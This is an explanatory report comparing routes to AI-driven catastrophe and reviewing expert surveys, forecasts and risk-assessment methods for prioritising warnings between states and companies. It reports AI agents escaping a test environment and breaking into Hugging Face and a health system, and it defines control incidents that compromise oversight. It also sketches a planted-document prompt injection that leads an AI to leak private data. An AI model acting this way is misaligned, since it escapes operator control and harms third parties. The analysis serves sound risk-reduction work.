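# Ranking the routes to AI catastrophe to decide which warnings and confidence-building measures come first

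## The four routes, and what warnings can do about them

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic, in several ways. A government could start a war over something it misread. An AI system could do damage that nobody wanted. People could use AI as a weapon. AI could also develop a dangerous ability before anyone had prepared for it. Proposed remedies range from research on controlling AI systems to international treaties. The easiest is to send a message. A company could tell its government that a system is out of control, or one government could tell another that an alarming event was not an attack. By September 2026, American and Chinese officials had discussed setting up a line for such messages about AI incidents.

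Officials have limited time and diplomatic goodwill, and a warning that helps with one danger may do nothing for another. Deciding which warnings to arrange first requires judging how the dangers compare and what a warning can change.

### Four routes to large-scale harm

A route is a causal path from an AI-related event to large-scale harm. *Miscalculation* is a harmful decision by a state that has misread another's actions, systems or intentions. The US military came close to one in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that an intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces planned to intercept it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an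 analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a strong claim given that no boarding took place, and the whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Still, the event was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused serious harm but did not.

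An *accident* is harm from an AI system doing what nobody responsible for it intended. This includes loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct the system. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) defined the core of this route in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's means of oversight or limits on the task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker ordered it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a computer system is the target.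 In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agencies' definition is narrower than "accident", since a system can stay inside all its limits and still give a disastrous wrong answer.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. In February 2026, the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed a case titled *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns*. The Chinese officials impersonated American ones to threaten dissidents, fabricated death notices and tried to smear Japan's prime minister. This caused real harm but fell far short of catastrophe. At its most severe, misuse could lead to something like an engineered pandemic.

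A *capability jump* is a gain in what AI can do that comes faster than others expected or prepared for. The developer (a company or laboratory that builds the most capable general-purpose models) may see the gain well before anyone else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts a small example from 2022. Researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that may be deadlier.

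That experiment harmed nobody. Jumps cause harm only if someone misuses the new ability, a system goes wrong with it, or a state reacts badly to the news. Jumps deserve separate treatment because people can warn about them earlier, when harm has become possible but has not yet happened.

### How one route leads into another

The ship case fits two routes. It began with a chatbot's error, but the harm would have come from an American decision to board, which makes it miscalculation as well. The more worrying version is an accident in one country that looks like an attack to another. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, described it in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, each side would need a way to persuade the other that the agent had acted alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua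 University likewise argued that less trust makes such an event more dangerous, because neither side can tell a faulty model from a deliberate act.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how long that uncertainty can last even between two companies in the same industry. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it and went to law enforcement. OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A rival state could easily retaliate within five days. Even if a message saying "our AI did it by itself" arrived promptly, the recipient would need some reason to believe it, because a guilty government would say the same thing.

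Weapons make this harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Meserole's warning, from a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command, that a military AI accident would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if another state took it for aggression. The paper concludes that states should agree on communication protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "flash war", in which automated defences on both sides respond to an error by attacking and counter-attacking before any human can intervene. They compare this to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market recovered quickly, but a flash war would leave no time for the two sides to contact each other.

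Capability jumps can also contribute to miscalculation, because a state that learns of a rival's sudden advance may take it as preparation for an attack. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure channels between senior American and Chinese AI and cybersecurity officials. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it as somewhat likely that states will become less able to de-escalate a crisis, because AI-generated disinformation degrades the information they rely on. It allows that AI tools for communication and early warning could offset or even reverse this effect if states deploy them in time. The paper does not settle whether this will happen, and there is little evidence yet either way.

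These crossings explain why earlier writers divided the field differently. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the risks by cause into four categories: malicious use (intentional); an AI race (structural), in which competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them; organisational risks (accidental), meaning accidents that arise from complex technology and the organisations building it; and rogue AIs (internal to the AI), which people fail to control. Malicious use corresponds to misuse, and it covers governments that use AI to entrench their power as well as terrorists. Organisational risks and rogue AIs mostly belong under accident, although a model that leaks through poor security may end in misuse. The AI race matches none of the four routes because it is a condition that makes accidents more likely in companies that hurry and miscalculation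 more likely in armies that automate. The 2023 scheme has no separate category for capability jumps. Sorting by cause suits a search for remedies of every kind, but sorting by event is more useful for warnings, because a company can notify someone of a specific event such as a break-in, while it would be hard to give notice of a race.

### Expected loss, and what it leaves out

To compare routes, analysts need at least two quantities. Likelihood is the probability that an event happens within a stated period. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, on a stated scale such as deaths or dollars. Expected loss is one multiplied by the other:

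expected loss = likelihood × severity

In an invented example, one danger has a 20 per cent chance of happening in a year and would kill 50 people, so its expected loss is 10 deaths a year. Another has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and would kill a million, so its expected loss is 100 deaths a year. By expected loss the rarer danger is ten times worse, although most years, and probably most lifetimes, would pass without it.

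The value of a measure is the expected loss multiplied by the share of that loss the measure removes, so the rare event should not automatically get the first warning system, even if its expected loss is larger. Suppose a notification scheme would halve the deaths expected from the common, smaller danger or, at equal cost, remove 1 per cent of those expected from the rare one. It would prevent an average of five deaths a year from the common danger and one from the rare danger, so the common danger should come first. If the scheme could remove 6 per cent of the deaths expected from the rare danger, that danger should come first instead. Priorities therefore depend heavily on the share of each loss a measure would remove, which rankings of risk do not include.

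For a warning, that number is the product of four factors. The first three are the chances, each given the one before, that somebody notices the event and recognises what it is, that the message leaves in time, and that it reaches a person or body with the power to act. The fourth is the share of the harm that the action averts. If the chances are 80, 50 and 50 per cent and action averts half the harm, the warning removes a tenth of the expected loss. If any factor is zero, the warning removes none of it. Early warning, in this sense, is information that arrives while there is still time to prevent or limit harm, and plenty of accurate information arrives too late.

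Recent cases show that warnings can fail at different points. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health system in June 2026, but the company did not discover this until August and told the government in September, so the first failure was in detection. In a flash war, there would be too little time to warn anyone. The ship case is harder to address with notifications, because China had no event to report and the American forces could not have reported an error that they did not know they were making. A review inside the US military stopped the operation. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, drew the fitting lesson that intelligence agencies should keep their old discipline of checking information against several sources. Washington might have used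 a direct line to ask Beijing about the cargo, but only if someone there had first doubted the report, and the answer would have helped only if they had believed it.

Expected loss has other weaknesses as a guide. Because the routes overlap, a war that starts with a runaway agent could appear under both accident and miscalculation, and adding the two would count the same deaths twice. Measuring loss in deaths also treats extinction as just a very large number, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put catastrophes from which humanity could not recover in a separate category. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. In their example, military leaders accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because they believe the alternative is a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. A government that reasons this way may hold back a warning that would have made the world as a whole safer.

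### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats have long used confidence-building measures, often voluntary arrangements that reduce uncertainty between parties who do not trust each other. The idea took shape in the Cold War. Ioana Puscas's history of the concept for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. It starts with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which provided for notice of naval exercises. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers. Agreements in 1986 and 1990 added verification and routine inspections.

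*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), an earlier paper on the same subject, describes the limits of these measures. They do not remove the causes of a conflict, and states may apply them selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them after a change of government. Because they are voluntary, they are hard to verify, though this has also sometimes encouraged states to join. They help in cases like Puscas's example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. A believable explanation doesn't settle the quarrel behind the tension, but it can still change what the neighbour does next.

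### Sharing, notification and response

The vocabulary is newer among AI developers, and people often confuse its terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its distinctions are summarized below.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
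|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Main actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

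The Forum describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. A notification in the wider sense is a message to a named recipient that a specified kind of event has happened or is about to happen. The recipient may be a rival state, and the message may come before the event, as with the naval exercises of 1972. The timing matters for early warning because a report about a completed break-in comes too late for that victim, though it may protect the next one.

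How much a reporting scheme catches depends on its trigger, the condition that obliges or invites someone to send a notification. The Forum wants narrow triggers. It argues that broad ones would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would stop sharing early signs voluntarily if doing so might create a legal duty to report. It would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing. NIST, NSA and CISA, by contrast, define near misses in AI control separately, as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping triggers narrow, though the worry about overload is sound. But a narrow trigger that leaves out near misses discards evidence about rare disasters, because near misses are usually far more common than the disasters.

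The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create any capacity to respond. Even a prompt report achieves nothing if nobody with authority reads it. The Forum advises governments and companies to build reporting duties and response capacity together, with named staff and agreed procedures.

Any danger raises four questions. How often does it happen, and over what period? How bad is it, on what scale, and could people recover from it? How much time passes between the first sign somebody could notice and the harm? Who can act in that time?

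## How 272 experts ranked AI risks

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can work out how likely one is by counting past cases. Researchers usually survey experts instead. Most of these surveys have asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, which is little help to an official who must choose between dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team based at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts to compare 24 separate risks.

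### How the survey worked

A Delphi study is a survey that runs in several rounds. Participants answer anonymously and explain their reasoning. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and participants can revise their answers. Because comments are anonymous, well-known participants have less influence than they would in a meeting. People who disagreed only because they had misunderstood a definition can also correct themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 earlier Delphi studies on AI, from 2014 to 2024, on subjects that included health care and manufacturing.

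Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. To qualify, people needed two years' work in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Nearly half worked at universities. Only 12 worked in government and nine at companies that build the most advanced AI, so the panel included few of the people who would have to send or receive a warning.

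The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The listed risks range from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency.

The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, they split 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level seemed. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

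| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
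| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study.

Suppose an expert gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 30 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic. That expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Numbering the levels from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and weighting each by its points, gives a mean severity of 3.45. Saeri and colleagues averaged both figures across the experts and ranked the risks by mean severity.

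Two risks with the same mean severity can have very different expected death tolls. A risk that is certain to kill 99 people scores 3. A risk with an even chance of causing no harm or killing over a million people also scores 3, although its expected death toll is at least 5,000 times higher. The chance of reaching the top severity level is therefore more useful for comparing catastrophes.

### What the panel concluded

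The experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. On that assumption, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table below lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and the last column gives the closest of the four routes.

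| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance after mitigation | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | Capability jump, in part |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | None |
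| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | Accident, in part |

The order within this group means very little, because three risks tie on severity and the intervals for catastrophe overlap heavily. Those intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that experts are wrong as a group. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also change the list. The experts gave misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values, about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That is higher than the figure for false information, yet misalignment is not in the top five by mean severity.

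After mitigation, five risks remained above 10 per cent, three at 12 per cent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11 per cent (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent. By these figures, reasonable efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks by a little under half, and from competitive dynamics by more than half.

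These reductions cover every cost-effective measure at once, so they don't show the share of the loss that a single measure would remove. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so different experts may have pictured different policies. Some of the larger reductions may also reflect only higher starting points. The team did not ask which measures would work, so estimating what a notification scheme would achieve requires a survey about measures.

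### Where the ranking fits the four routes

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the best match because it covers people who misuse AI to write malware, design weapons or cause mass harm. Even this category is broad. It includes both a lone criminal with a chatbot and a government that builds autonomous weapons, and the government's programme could also contribute to miscalculation if a rival misread it.

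The dangerous capabilities category is broader than the capability-jump route, because its definition concerns what an AI system can do, even if the ability developed slowly and as expected. The harm could come through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so much of that 21.5 per cent belongs under misuse and accident.

False information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, so it falls mostly under accident. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo would be an example. Misalignment fits accident more closely, and the survey has separate headings for unreliable systems and for failures among several interacting AI agents. Competitive dynamics is a condition that makes several routes more dangerous, like the "AI race" in the 2023 scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Power centralisation is an outcome that people could bring about deliberately or drift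 into.

The survey has no separate heading for miscalculation. One panellist wrote that AI failures in national security could have "cascading geopolitical consequences", and another that competition might worsen tensions between states, but nobody estimated the probability of a war started by miscalculation. The survey results therefore cannot be used to rank the four routes against one another, though they give some support to treating misuse as a leading danger.

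### A million deaths or $100 billion

The top level of the scale covers very different events, such as a wave of cybercrime that costs $100 billion but kills nobody and a pandemic that kills two million people. Treating the dollar and death thresholds as equal would value a life at $100,000. The experts did not have to record which kind of harm they had in mind, so nobody can tell whether a rating reflects deaths or financial losses.

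Financial losses can also build up without any single disaster. The team first set the threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion, then raised it after trying the questions on six experts, because cybercrime already costs more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Some panellists thought the world had already passed the new threshold too. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by five years. Another wrote much the same about cyberattacks that use AI. If losses are counted this way, catastrophe is close to certain, because current losses only have to continue.

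Most of the panel cannot have read the question that way, or the average for weapons and cyberattacks would have been far above 21 per cent. A minority could still have raised it substantially. If 15 of every 100 experts were certain of catastrophe and the other 85 gave it a 7 per cent chance, the average would be 21 per cent. The real distribution may look different, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes. Some forecasters use a geometric mean to reduce the effect of a single high answer. When four members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a third world war at 10, 10, 12 and 40 per cent, the group reported 15 per cent rather than the ordinary average of 18.

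Saeri and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could push some risks across that level. They argue that comparing 24 such different risks requires a common scale, and that they used the best one available. That is a reasonable defence of using the scale to decide which risks deserve attention, but not of using it to make claims about how many people will die.

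News coverage left out the distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said people would consider 10 per cent risks intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison would be damning if the experts were mainly thinking of deaths, but it is much weaker if many of them were thinking of fraud.

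### Selection, overlap and the five-year limit

Some of the panel volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. The team also invited 826 people, directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be unusually concerned, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack.

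A subtler problem is that the ranking compares answers from different groups. The experts who rated environmental harm were a smaller and different set from those who rated weapons and cyberattacks, so a risk can rank higher because its own specialists are more pessimistic. Another question avoids this problem because the whole panel saw all 24 risks and each expert picked the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 per cent each). Competitive dynamics, which tied for first place on severity, dropped out of the top five.

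Three risks appear in both top fives and stay above 10 per cent after mitigation: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation. These are the most likely to be the panel's real priorities. Their presence on both lists makes it less likely that the wording of one question produced the result, though the whole panel could still share a bias.

The comments suggest that the repeated rounds did some good. After reading other people's arguments, one expert revised their scores for competitive dynamics because they concluded that quite severe harms can begin with companies cutting corners on safety. Another refused to join a majority that they thought had misunderstood how false information spreads. A Delphi study collects reasons as well as numbers, even for dangers that have no history, but it cannot check whether the reasons are right. A single probability also doesn't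 show which step in a disaster an expert doubts, so some analysts estimate the probability of each step instead.

Adding the risks together would be a mistake, because they are not independent and one event can fall under several headings. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. But if all the catastrophes the experts imagined were the same few events, the overall chance could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall probability, and they warn readers against deriving one.

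The team chose a five-year period as a compromise because it thought three years would tie experts too closely to existing AI, while ten to fifteen would add uncertainty without making the results more useful. Dangers that build up slowly will tend to look smaller over five years than over fifty. The experts also answered before the agent break-ins of 2026, which might have changed some experts' views on accidents.

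### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments also collect judgements by asking participants for probabilities of precisely worded events with deadlines, then scoring the answers when the deadlines pass. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world events, and encouraged them to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that recruited 22 people for their opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

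The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly to track how their views change. LEAP's 2026 questions covered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050.

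The Delphi panel's highest figure for 2030 is about 70 times larger than LEAP's. LEAP's respondents were also AI experts, so differences between specialists and superforecasters cannot explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from how the two studies define a catastrophe. LEAP's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths, and LEAP's question leaves out financial losses. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about the 2022 tournament, whose estimates for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

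They also argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because a tenfold margin around 10 per cent runs from 1 to 100 per cent. The question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so it combines deaths and financial losses in the same way.

Separate questions for each kind and size of harm would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked biology and biosecurity experts about a single event, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September 2026, uses a series of thresholds, from a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026),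 in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something about the larger ones from them. Forecasters who repeatedly misjudge events that kill a thousand people deserve less trust when they forecast events that would kill a billion.

The AI models that make AIRO's forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050, close to the human experts' range. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, as an open challenge. Estimating the value of a warning means answering a conditional question, such as how much the danger would fall if two governments agreed to notify each other.

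Some critics reject such numbers for the most extreme outcomes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are not based on any validated model or method, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses. Its writers do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises LEAP. Their criticism applies most strongly to extinction, which would leave nobody to check the forecast, and less to cybercrime losses, which forecasters can estimate starting from past figures.

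### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AI catastrophe, but some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

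The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

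Not all forecasts were this far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, forecasters expected 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7 per cent. The one large miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills relevant to both misuse and runaway agents. Forecasters expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82 per cent.

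All these forecasts concern what AI can do or what it earns, not how much harm it causes. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Hanania likewise argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that predictions of rapid improvement have been correct, but the predicted transformation of the world has yet to appear. The damage AI does depends on who uses a new ability, how well defences hold and how governments respond, and defenders get better AI too. The forecasting record is therefore no reason to multiply every estimate of catastrophe by a correction factor.

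Superforecasters have been among the least accurate forecasters on AI, so their past accuracy on other subjects is a weaker reason to trust their low estimates. Forecasters who have been surprised this often should also expect more surprises, including jumps in capability. If dangerous abilities arrive earlier than officials plan for, governments and companies will have less time to set up a warning system before they need it.

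## Estimating risk by following a chain of events

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors write down the steps by which an accident could unfold, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Readers can then see which events the estimate is based on, which they cannot do with a probability from an expert survey. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a way to apply this method to general-purpose AI.

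### How engineers assess reactors and aircraft

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how likely and how severe accidents are by studying the sequences of events that could lead to them. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

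An event tree runs forwards from something going wrong, such as a reactor losing coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. A release of radiation by this path would happen about once in a million years.

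A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The emergency cooling might fail if both pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. If each pump independently fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. If the power supply fails 0.75 per cent of the time, the cooling fails about 1 per cent of the time, and the power supply causes three-quarters of those failures. A second power supply would therefore help much more than a third pump.

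Regulators can turn such figures into limits. Some aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

These calculations depend on knowing a system's parts and how often they fail. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI because nobody can split a neural network into components with known failure rates, there is little history to draw on, and the system may fail in ways nobody listed. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

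### The version for AI

The AI version keeps the chains but uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Assessors cannot list every way an AI system could cause harm, so they begin by listing hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm the system could cause by succeeding at something nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and by failing at something people did want, as the chatbot did with the Chinese ship's cargo.

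Next, assessors trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. For example, an attacker plants a document among the files that an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document, follows its hidden instructions and forwards private data to outsiders. Assessors can also start from a harm, such as mass manipulation of the public, and ask what an AI system would need to cause it. Working in both directions makes it easier to notice missing steps.

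They then place the harm on a scale with six levels. It covers several kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | Small trade sanctions |
| 2 Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | Border skirmishes |
| 3 Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Limited regional war |
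| 4 Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | Major-power conflict in a strategic region |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | Large-scale invasion or conventional war |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | Nuclear war between major powers |

Unlike the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which had no heading for miscalculation, this scale grades wars explicitly. It also values a life more highly, with four of its six levels equating one death with $10 million, compared with $100,000 at the top of the survey's scale. Level 4 equates a death with only $1 million, but this may be an error, and the intended threshold may have been $400 billion.

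Likelihood has nine levels, most of them covering a tenfold range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. To choose one, assessors break the pathway into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. For misuse, a simple version is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Test results can inform the estimates for individual steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for instance, assessors would treat that as partial evidence about how often a real attacker would succeed. A lookup table then converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

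Throughout, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, their possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons, and the team adopts the highest estimate that remains. The summary also shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. Using the highest values guards against complacency, but a larger team, or one that thinks of more scenarios, will tend to report a higher risk for the same system. The results are therefore not comparable with survey averages.

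### Little testing so far

Wisakanto and colleagues do not report a completed assessment of any real AI system. Specialists from high-risk industries reviewed the framework and particularly liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainties. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before an assessment begins. The framework's spreadsheet was in initial user testing, and the project's website, PRA for AI, lists a detailed case study as upcoming. There is no evidence yet on whether two teams assessing the same system would reach similar results.

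The closest thing to a trial is a separate paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It first estimates the risk in each scenario without AI, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. It then estimates how much AI raises each factor, based on how well AI performs on hacking tests such as Cybench. The paper also compares people's estimates with those from AI models.

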